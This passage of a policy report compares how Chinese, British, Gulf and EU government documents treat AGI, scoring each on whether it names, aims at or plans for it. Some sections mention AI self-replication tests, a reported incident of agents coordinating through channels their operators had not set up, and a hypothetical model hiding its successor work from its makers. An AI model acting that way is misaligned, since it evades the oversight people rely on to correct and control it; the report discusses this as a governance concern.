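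The government has also prepared, in general terms, for job losses, another possible effect of AGI. In the employment chapter, it promises to respond to AI's impact on jobs and to improve its mechanism for preventing large-scale unemployment. Officials could use that mechanism whether people lost their jobs to AGI or to much simpler software. It would probably be too small to handle a permanent fall in the demand for labour, because the policies around it are mainly training, job placement and support for employers.

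The plan says the government wants to explore "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in DigiChina's forum on the plan that this means officials let a new technology develop and step in once a concrete risk appears. The government has not said what would count as a trigger in AI. Waiting for visible harm is a dangerous way to regulate a system that might be hard to switch off by then.

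### The three tests

Applied to the main documents, the tests give these results:

| Document | Names AGI | Aims at AGI | Plans for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | Doubtful | No | No |
| Politburo summary, April 2023 | Unclear | Only if the term means AGI | No |
| Beijing city's measures, May 2023 | Yes | Yes, as a subject of research | No |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | No | No | No |
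| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Probably | Weakly: it sets no target | No, though it covers AI emergencies in general |

Beijing city passes the second test because its researchers have instructions to find new paths to AGI and an institute to do it in. The central government comes close, since it wants to know how AGI might be reached but has not committed to reaching it. Its support for Zhu's laboratory is stronger evidence of such a goal than anything in the five-year plan. The central government still goes further than America's AI Action Plan does.

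None of the five documents passes the third test. If DeepSeek, rather than an American company, announced a model that was designing its own successor, officials could require a security assessment under the five-year plan, and a monitoring system might already have alerted them. Chinese regulators can also give orders to a company more easily than American regulators can. But the plan does not specify which officials should decide whether the research may continue, and an official judged on the adoption of AI would have good reason to allow it.

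## What do Britain's AI plans say about AGI?

Britain's main AI plan, from January 2025, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The government leaves extreme dangers to a separate research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models but cannot give orders to the companies that make them. In November 2026 the institute warned the prime minister that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. By then, ministers had still not delivered the law on powerful models they had promised almost two years earlier.

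### The 2023 approach

The British government wrote about AGI as early as September 2021, when it said in its national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. In October 2023 it published papers on frontier AI. One had a section on loss of control, which covered both people handing too many decisions to AI and AI systems seeking influence of their own. In another, the Government Office for Science set out five scenarios for 2030 and concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out a threat to human existence from future systems that people failed to control.

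These papers were preparation for the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named unintended problems of control as one possible cause, but they did not mention AGI. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the government interpreted AI safety for the summit as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That interpretation is broad enough to cover both an AGI that escapes control and a biased hiring tool.

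The same month, Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, the world's first body of its kind. According to *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament by AI minister Kanishka Narayan, the institute was to study what the most advanced systems can do, help developers make models safer before release, and give ministers independent evidence.

The institute soon had trouble getting access to models, because it depended on the companies' goodwill. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although such testing was meant to be a focus of its work. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that a House of Lords committee found government policy too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety" and wanted more attention to opportunity and near-term risks.

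### The 50 recommendations

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and within days asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write a new plan. Clifford had been the previous prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He therefore almost certainly knew the arguments about AGI when he left the subject out of the plan.

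The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 13 January 2025, does not contain the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "loss of control". "Frontier" appears 19 times. Two of these uses are in the recommendation on the safety institute, and most of the others concern companies, research and Britain's stake in the industry.

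Each group of recommendations depends on a view of how AI will develop, which Clifford sometimes states and sometimes leaves implicit:

| Subject | Recommendations | Main measures | View of future AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1–6 | Twenty times more public research computing by 2030; special zones for data centres | The need for computing will grow about fourfold a year |
| Data | 7–13 | A National Data Library; at least five valuable public datasets opened to researchers | Models will keep needing new, high-quality data |
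| Skills | 14–22 | Tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030; headhunting of top researchers | Human experts will stay scarce |
| Regulation and safety | 23–30 | More support for the institute; regulators that encourage innovation | Frontier models will need some rules |
| Adoption | 31–49 | Trials of AI in public services, then national use of what works | Today's AI is already useful |
| Home-grown AI | 50 | A unit called UK Sovereign AI to back British companies | AI may dominate the economy and national security by 2029 |

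Clifford's figures on computing show that he did not expect the state to build AGI. If the need for computing grew fourfold a year, it would rise about a thousandfold in five years, and a twentyfold expansion of public computing would cover little more than two years of that growth. Clifford also writes that training a frontier model took 10,000 times more computing power in 2024 than in 2019, and he expects a similar rate of growth, more than sixfold a year, until 2029. Public computers would fall further behind those of companies even if the government met its target.

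The recommendations on skills would become outdated if AI systems took over much of AI research. Clifford wants Britain to attract more of the world's top 1,000 AI researchers, which makes sense only while people remain the main source of new ideas. The adoption measures are much less likely to become outdated. His examples include assistants that save employees up to 20% of their time and a tool that marked primary-school literacy work with 92% accuracy. Schools and offices would benefit from these tools even if AI never improved again.

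The AI Opportunities Action Plan comes closest to discussing AGI in Recommendation 50. Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, expected systems that plan and act towards a goal to arrive "very soon", and they did. He wanted a new government unit, UK Sovereign AI, to offer promising companies investment, data, computing sites and contact with the security services. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and influence over frontier AI governance.

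Clifford calls this an "asymmetric bet". If progress slows, Britain still gains from using today's models, and if it continues, Britain owns part of an enormously important industry. He thinks investing and preparing too little is much riskier than doing too much. But his reasoning omits the case in which progress continues and people lose control of the resulting AI, which would make a stake in the company that built it worth very little. Clifford's best answer would be that countries with frontier companies will have more influence over safety, though this helps only if they use that influence in time.

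### What the government accepted

In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), published the same day, the UK government agreed to 47 of the recommendations and partly agreed to two. On the remaining one, about copyright, it pointed to a consultation. The response does not mention AGI or superintelligence either. It uses "frontier" four times, always about companies or Britain's stake in the technology.

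The most important passage on AGI in the government's response is its reply to recommendation 23. Clifford had asked the government to keep supporting the institute and to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. Ministers promised to consult on a law to address "the critical risks associated with the next generation of the most powerful AI models". They also intended to establish the institute in law. The timetable given for these commitments was spring 2025.

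DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reported that ministers had met 38 of the 50 commitments. They had designated five zones for data centres, promised £2 billion for computing and set aside up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit. The update does not mention AGI, superintelligence or the promised law.

### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its research on loss of control grew, although the new name could suggest a retreat from the Bletchley agenda. In 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests covering the steps an AI system would need to take to copy itself, such as renting a server and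 obtaining a model's weights. It also launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend.

DSIT's update puts the institute's funding at £240 million. The institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026. Narayan told Parliament that the institute found in May that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year. The newest models were improving even faster.

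The AI Security Institute now also studies automated AI research. Its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, says that AI agents already write code and run experiments at AI companies, while people still set priorities and judge the results. It warns that faster research could outpace safety testing, but adds that progress could also slow down.

Narayan's statement of 7 September lists the institute itself, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, among organisations whose agents had taken consequential actions that nobody intended. In one reported case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels that their operators had not set up. The institute stopped the affected work, investigated and published its findings. Narayan said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He also announced that the government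 would build a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The team and a biosecurity programme will share £115 million.

### The missing bill

In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. Without a law on AI safety, the institute could not require either company to allow testing.

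The fullest criticism came on 18 November from the Commons committee that oversees the business and science ministry. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs praised the institute's research but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". They identified ten gaps in British rules, four of which would be especially serious if a company were close to AGI:

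- The government has no legal right to examine a model.
- Controls on training and on a company's internal use of its models are insufficient.
- Developers have no general duty to report AI incidents.
- Nobody has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The second gap matters most for automated AI research, because a company would do that research with models it has not released. But a British law could not close the gap everywhere. The committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could still set conditions for selling models in Britain, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

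### Superintelligence in Parliament

In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to prohibit superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were exploring other interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. A month later, Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*) found that the government was still struggling to agree how strict its rules should be and which risks they should address.

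A ban on superintelligence would have to define the term, because a looser definition would outlaw systems that the strict definition from Genewein and colleagues would allow. Regulators would also have to predict a model's abilities before training finished, because otherwise they could act only after someone had broken the ban.

Burnham addressed the danger himself on 30 November, in an announcement that used neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". The day before, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had sent him their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that AI that improves itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". They found "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques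 would be adequate for much more capable systems, but stressed their uncertainty about the future. Their warning doesn't contradict Narayan's reassurance in September, which was about incidents with existing models.

When Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked about companies that use AI to improve AI, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He then announced a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under its four principles:

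1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene.
2. Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for his summit in November 2027. But so far he has asked companies to be transparent and offered to evaluate their models, which leaves the decision with them.

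### Is anyone in charge?

Britain's documents make more sense when read as a division of labour. Clifford dealt with growth and recommended more support for the institute, which dealt with extreme risk. This arrangement is sensible because researchers can be franker about danger if nobody also judges them on investment, and companies may share more with scientists than with a regulator. Clifford wanted any new rules to preserve the trust the institute had built. The institute's £240 million in funding, almost half of what ministers set aside for Sovereign AI, also shows that they took its work seriously.

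The weakness is that research does not settle who should act on its findings. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wanted a new oversight body with real powers. Most of its evidence concerned harms such as deepfakes and discrimination, so it bears on AGI only indirectly. The business committee's evidence is more direct. That committee asked the government for one strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together, which would have been unnecessary if the plan and the institute already amounted to one.

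The critics were largely right until 30 November. If the institute had found that a model in London was designing its own successor and hiding this from its makers, it could have told ministers, but they had no AI law under which to stop the work. Burnham's committee is an improvement because it is responsible for both AI's opportunities and its dangers. Ministers who want to protect a promising company will have to argue with those who think it is dangerous, in front of someone who can settle the dispute. The committee still lacks the legal powers to enforce a decision on a company that refuses to comply.

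### The three tests

| Document | Names AGI | Aims at AGI | Plans for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | No | No |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | No | No | No |
| Government response, January 2025 | No | No | Partly: it promised a law on the most powerful models |
| One Year On, January 2026 | No | No | No |
| Burnham's announcement, November 2026 | No | No | Partly: a cabinet committee will deal with AI's risks |

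Clifford's plan fails the second test for much the same reason as America's. He wanted British companies "at the frontier", a goal they could reach even if no one ever built AGI.

On the third test, Britain already has more of what it needs than its plan suggests. AISI studies loss of control and automated research, and its directors can get a warning to the prime minister within a day. Burnham also named a specific danger, AI that builds better AI without people, which officials can observe more easily than the arrival of "AGI". A working plan would also need a threshold for that danger and a list of what the cabinet committee must do once a model crosses it, but Burnham has not announced either.

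## Are the Gulf states planning for AGI or for AI infrastructure?

The Gulf states are planning mainly for AI infrastructure and for more AI in government offices. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building a huge data centre for OpenAI, which openly pursues superintelligence, but the UAE's announcements about AI in government do not mention AGI. Saudi Arabia has an AGI goal, but it comes from a research agency and has a target date of 2050.

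### AI agents in government

The main national strategies are too old to settle the question. The UAE launched its strategy in 2017, Qatar published one in 2019, and the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) published its *National Strategy for Data & AI* in 2020. All three appeared before ChatGPT, so later documents are better evidence of what these governments now think about AGI.

The emirate of Abu Dhabi has a digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 with a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion). In its announcement, *Abu Dhabi to be the world’s first fully AI-native government*, the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement promises to automate every government process and introduce more than 200 AI tools. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

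The UAE's federal government went further in 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, said he wanted half of its sectors and services to use AI agents within two years for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, a taskforce under the minister of cabinet affairs will lead the work, and the government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. According to the office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the cabinet later defined each ministry's responsibilities and began training 80,000 employees. The UAE had already decided in June 2025 to make its national AI system an advisory member of the cabinet, according to GovConExec.

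This is diffusion on an unusual scale, and the framework does not mention AGI either. It is still relevant to loss of control, because a ministry that had moved half its work to agents would struggle to switch them off. The UAE promises to introduce the agents in phases and assess them continuously, but a minister who is assessed on speed has a reason to overlook bad results.

The UAE's new AI and Data Authority will write the next national strategy. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* lists its other duties, which include managing government data, setting standards and supporting cybersecurity. The list does not include AGI. But the authority reports directly to the cabinet, and Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs it, so it would be the obvious choice if the government wanted a body to prepare for AGI.

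Emirati officials make large claims for AI. In the Arabic preface to a January 2025 UAE government paper on reimagining public and private services, they describe AI as the start of a new stage of human civilisation. But the paper itself is about how to deliver services.

### Saudi Arabia's goal for 2050

In February 2025 Mohammed Alotaibi, the acting head of Saudi Arabia's Research, Development and Innovation Authority, presented a national research framework at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. Its three "moonshot" goals are five "cognitive cities" by 2040, a large and reliable quantum computer by 2045, and "aligned artificial general intelligence" by 2050. This account relies on *AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals*, a report of the presentation in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, so the framework's own wording may differ slightly.

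This goal is clearer than anything in China's five-year plan. It also specifies "aligned" AGI, so a laboratory that built an AGI it could not control would not meet it. The 2050 date is the weak part. Amodei expects powerful AI within a year or two, and if he is even roughly right, foreign companies will have had AGI for two decades by then. Saudi researchers would be copying a technology that had already changed the world.

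Saudi officials are familiar with the subject of AGI. In a study summarised in Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence*, SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority, distinguishes AGI from superintelligence and reports that some experts expect AGI by 2030 and others between 2040 and 2060. It also notes that no country has rules specifically for AGI, and calls for governments to coordinate. SDAIA contributed to the first International AI Safety Report as well, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia contributes to preparing first international report on AI safety* (2025).

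It is less clear that this knowledge has changed what they do. In April 2026 SDAIA published a national framework for managing AI risks. *What Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework means for organisations*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, calls it the country's first national guide of its kind. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches national AI risk framework* describes four phases, from defining the scope of an assessment to continuous monitoring, and seven categories of risk. Public and private organisations in every sector can apply the framework to their own systems. It would help a hospital choose safe software, but an AGI built abroad would require decisions that no single organisation could make.

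Superintelligence also comes up at Saudi investment conferences. The FII Institute (2025), which runs the Future Investment Initiative in Riyadh, spent one page of its conference report on whether superintelligence could save or harm humanity. The conference had 246 panels and discussions and produced announcements worth $50 billion. A discussion there shows little more than that Saudi officials and investors consider the subject respectable.

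### Stargate UAE and the other computing projects

The largest Gulf project is the UAE-US AI Campus, which the two governments announced during Trump's visit in May 2025. The plan is for 5 gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. The developer is G42, an AI company that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls.

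Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. To get Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in OpenAI's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The project is a little late. *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, from the promotional site UAE Preferred, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts. On 18 November the research group Epoch AI still listed no working capacity. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. Those dates are rough, because Epoch's latest satellite image of the site was a year old.

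War has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours after American and Israeli airstrikes in early 2026, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread the later data centres around the country and are considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

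Saudi Arabia's planned project is bigger. Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. At the cost per gigawatt that Epoch estimates for Stargate UAE, 6 gigawatts would cost about $227 billion, so the first round would cover roughly 1% of it. For now, the 6 gigawatts are best read as an ambition. Qatar started later, when its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Qai, in December 2025. That same month, Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture.

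### Who is supposed to use all this?

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced models. This is probably true, but it does not explain the project's size. Epoch expects the finished one-gigawatt project to match the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit for comparing data centres. That is 25 chips for each of the 80,000 government employees now in training. Even if the government ran half its services on AI agents, most of the chips would be free for other users.

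The business plan therefore depends on foreign demand. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, presents AI services as a possible export industry. Epoch lists OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. The plan assumes that companies like OpenAI will need far more computing than they can get at home, that they will accept a site within range of Iranian missiles, and that the US government will keep approving the chip exports. Epoch cites reported export agreements that would allow about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At that rate, the site would fill slowly unless each new chip had the computing power of many H100s.

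Peng gives commercial reasons for the campus and Sheikh Mohammed gives administrative reasons for agents, and neither mentions AGI, so their statements match the UAE's documents. In Saudi Arabia, Alotaibi's speech went well beyond the 2020 strategy, whose headline goal, according to Middle East AI News, was to rank among the world's top 15 countries in AI.

### Is it a bet on AGI?

There is a good argument that building on this scale amounts to planning for AGI. A country does not usually build a single project that could use a quarter of its electricity just to provide everyday AI services such as help with email. But if AI could do most intellectual work, each gigawatt might do the work of a large labour force, and a state with 5 gigawatts would be very rich. SDAIA's own study cites the $500 billion Stargate programme in the United States as funding for AGI development. If that description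 is right, the Abu Dhabi branch of the same programme is presumably for AGI too.

Gulf funds may also take a more direct stake by buying shares in OpenAI. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If OpenAI's plans for superintelligence fail, its shares would lose much of their value, whereas a data centre could still be leased to other tenants.

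The opposing argument is that the Gulf states are building AI infrastructure to replace oil income. *Saudi Vision 2030 at Ten*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a country that needs other income as the world relies less on oil and gas, and finds that the war has made Gulf governments more determined to diversify. They have the land, energy and capital that data centres need, and they can earn rent from the AI that exists today. The UAE is also building in stages, so it can stop after 200 megawatts or one gigawatt if customers do not come.

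Chips age quickly, and an owner who wanted to recover $37.9 billion in five years would need about $7.6 billion a year in rent, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. Abu Dhabi spends about $1.2 billion a year on its entire digital strategy. The rest would have to come from tenants such as OpenAI, which relies on investors, some of them perhaps from the Gulf. If those investors lost faith in AGI, the Gulf states could lose the value of their shares and their best tenant at the same time.

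The first gigawatt looks like an infrastructure investment that could pay off without AGI, provided that demand for ordinary AI keeps growing. The full 5 or 6 gigawatts are closer to a bet on AGI, because they would pay off only if AI took over much more of the world's work than it has so far. A stake in OpenAI is closer still. But a government can make such bets without preparing for the effects of AGI.

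In response to the war, UAE officials have considered blast-resistant concrete, jamming equipment and backup power in case a missile hits a data centre. These measures protect infrastructure, whereas a plan for a dangerous model running inside the data centre would name the person who can order a shutdown. The UAE could cut the power to such a model because it hosts the data centre, while most governments could not do this to a model running abroad. Hidden sites with backup power are better protected from Iran but harder to shut down quickly.

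### The Arab Monetary Fund's measure of preparedness

On the usual measures, the Gulf states are well prepared for AI. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026), which the Arab Monetary Fund published in June, compares the AI or digital strategies of eleven Arab countries with their scores on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) index. The index covers digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation. The UAE scores 0.63, Saudi Arabia 0.58 and Qatar 0.53, against an average of 0.49 for the eleven countries and 0.63 for Europe.

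To find out what each strategy emphasises, Bendob gives every term a score:

> score = share of the document's words × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents that use the term)

A term that makes up 0.2% of one strategy and appears in none of the other ten scores 0.002 × log(11), or about 0.005, using natural logarithms. If all eleven strategies used the term, the logarithm would be zero and so would the score. The method therefore identifies what is distinctive about a strategy, which may not be what its writers cared about most.

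The main result, which Bendob calls a paradox, is that the better prepared a country is in some area, the less its strategy emphasises that area. The correlations are strong, from −0.67 for regulation to −0.83 for innovation (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Bendob warns that the leading countries may be complacent, but allows that they may have moved on to other problems. Timing may also explain the result, since the UAE and Saudi Arabia wrote their strategies years before the IMF launched its index in 2023.

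A second calculation in the study is less convincing. Bendob rescales both measures so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then subtracts preparedness from emphasis. This method guarantees that the gap is zero or negative for the best-prepared country and zero or positive for the worst-prepared. Some of the apparent complacency therefore results from the rescaling.

The study cannot show whether the strategies mention AGI, because Bendob searched for a fixed list of terms, such as "cloud", "upskilling" and "data protection", that did not include it. The IMF's index has a similar limit. Fast networks and skilled workers help a country use AI, and good regulators might help it control AI, but a country could score highly on all of these without anyone in government knowing what to do if AGI arrived.

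### How the Gulf documents score

| Document | Names AGI | Aims at AGI | Plans for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi's digital strategy, as announced in 2025 | No | No | No |
| UAE framework for AI agents, 2026 | No | No | No |
| UAE AI and Data Authority's announced duties | No | No | No |
| Saudi research framework, February 2025 | Yes | Yes, by 2050 | No |
| SDAIA's study of AGI governance | Yes | No | No, though it calls for coordinated rules |

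The Saudi research framework passes the second test more clearly than any national document from the US, China or the UK, except the American commission's advice to Congress. It fails the third because it is a plan for building AGI, and no known part of it covers what the government should do if someone else builds AGI first. SDAIA could fill that gap without much new work, since it has already studied AGI and has authority over AI across the kingdom. In the UAE, Al Olama's authority has a similar opportunity because it has a national strategy to write, and the country will soon host some of the world's most powerful computers.

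## How do other governments' strategies treat AGI?

The European Union's AI plan of April 2025 mentions AGI mainly as a reason to build bigger computers. South Korea proposed money for AGI "readiness" in its 2026 budget and would leave the work to the private sector. The widest comparison of other governments is a survey from Athens, but many of the texts it covers are too old or too narrow to show what a government thinks about AGI now.

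### The Athens survey

A May 2025 survey by Koundouri and colleagues, of the Athens University of Economics and Business, covers Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the UK, the US and the EU. They chose them because the documents were freely available online.

The survey's keyword count did not include AGI as a term or cover Russia. The survey also compared the texts under headings such as risk, auditing, public participation and gaps in the law, but AGI was not one of the headings. The comparison mentions AGI once, listing the lack of a "comprehensive AGI law" among Russia's gaps, although every other country in the survey also lacks one.

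Koundouri and colleagues found that none of the documents they examined addresses AGI, but their choice of texts weakens this finding. India's include an information technology law from 2000 and a strategy from 2018, and Norway's strategy dates from 2020. Canada's include a paper explaining a bill that the government has since dropped. The American texts are two memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI, and officials writing such rules have little reason to discuss AGI. Koundouri and colleagues suggest that lawmakers either consider their present laws adequate for AGI or plan to wait until somebody builds it. Both are possible, but for many of these texts the simpler explanation is that AGI was irrelevant to the drafters' task.

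They also draw hope from academic publishing, because the number of papers on AI law is growing faster than the number on AGI. This gives little reason for hope, since papers on AI law do not oblige governments to act.

The only EU document the survey covers is the AI Act. A month before the survey came out, the European Commission published a plan that does name AGI, so the survey's finding is wrong about EU policy as a whole.

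### AGI as a reason for gigafactories

In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), the European Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI, which it describes as "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities". It adds that further progress at the frontier, "including towards Artificial General Intelligence", requires helping companies to grow, and that public investment funds could attract private capital for this.

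Both sentences come from a section on "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for training models. The EU's best AI supercomputers had up to 25,000 advanced processors each in 2025, and a gigafactory would have more than 100,000. The Commission wants to raise €20 billion from public and private investors for up to five of them, or about €4 billion each. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, would run the competition to build them. The Commission is more open about what such computers may be for than the UAE, which is building a much larger site for OpenAI without mentioning AGI in its announcements.

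The rest of the plan concerns data, skills, easier compliance with the AI Act and wider use of AI, which only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted in 2024. The main text mentions neither superintelligence nor loss of control. The European Commission also writes that the EU should gain experience with the AI Act, then due to apply in full only in August 2027, before it considers any new AI law. Waiting that long even to consider new rules seems hard to justify for a government that expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI.

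It is debatable whether the plan makes AGI a goal. The Commission wants Europe to compete in training models that it expects to approach AGI, and it wants to help pay for the machines. But it doesn't commit Europe to building AGI, and its stated ambition to become a global leader in AI is a relative goal, like America's.

### "Now we expect this to happen already next year"

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has given dates in her speeches for when AI might approach human reasoning. In February 2025, she told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "some expect" this within a year, according to *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*. She was more definite at a budget conference on 20 May. She said that officials negotiating the current EU budget had thought this would happen around 2050, but that "now we expect this to happen already next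 year", according to the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU commits 90% of its money in advance, and she said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. The request is sensible, though uncommitted money would help as much in a war or a pandemic as in an AGI emergency. *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets her remark about human-level AI as a general shift towards earlier dates, not a precise prediction, and the context supports this.

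The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for the evidence behind von der Leyen's statement. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that about three months later the Commission cited professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four experts: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that in November 2025 more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, which they called "AI hype" from technology companies. Their letter had more than 200 signatures by the time *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argued that the Commission was relying on American executives during an AI bubble.

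Later events support the forecast more than the demand to retract it. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving unfamiliar puzzles in fewer steps than the median person, which is a fair example of approaching human reasoning. The critics' complaint about the evidence is stronger, because three of the four experts run companies that profit when governments believe their forecasts. The Commission would be in a better position if it could check such forecasts itself.

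Von der Leyen again relied on company heads in her State of the Union speech of 16 September 2026, but by then they were asking for restraint. According to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), she warned of growing dangers from self-improving models and called on Europe to "pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase. She planned to bring the leading American labs together to discuss the risks, and to work with Canada, the UK and others on testing models and early warning. She also said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it.

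This last remark moves the EU away from the gigafactory plan's ambition to compete at the frontier. On safety, the speech went well beyond the plan but assigned no one any duties. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked firm limits on AI, external testing of the strongest models, and a convincing plan for dealing with any system that nobody could show was under human control. The third test requires almost exactly such a plan.

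### What the EU lacks

The most detailed study of the EU's readiness for AGI is by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a joint report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They define AGI as systems that match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. They find that European governments fall short in their knowledge of what is happening at the frontier, their influence over it, and the coherence of their strategies.

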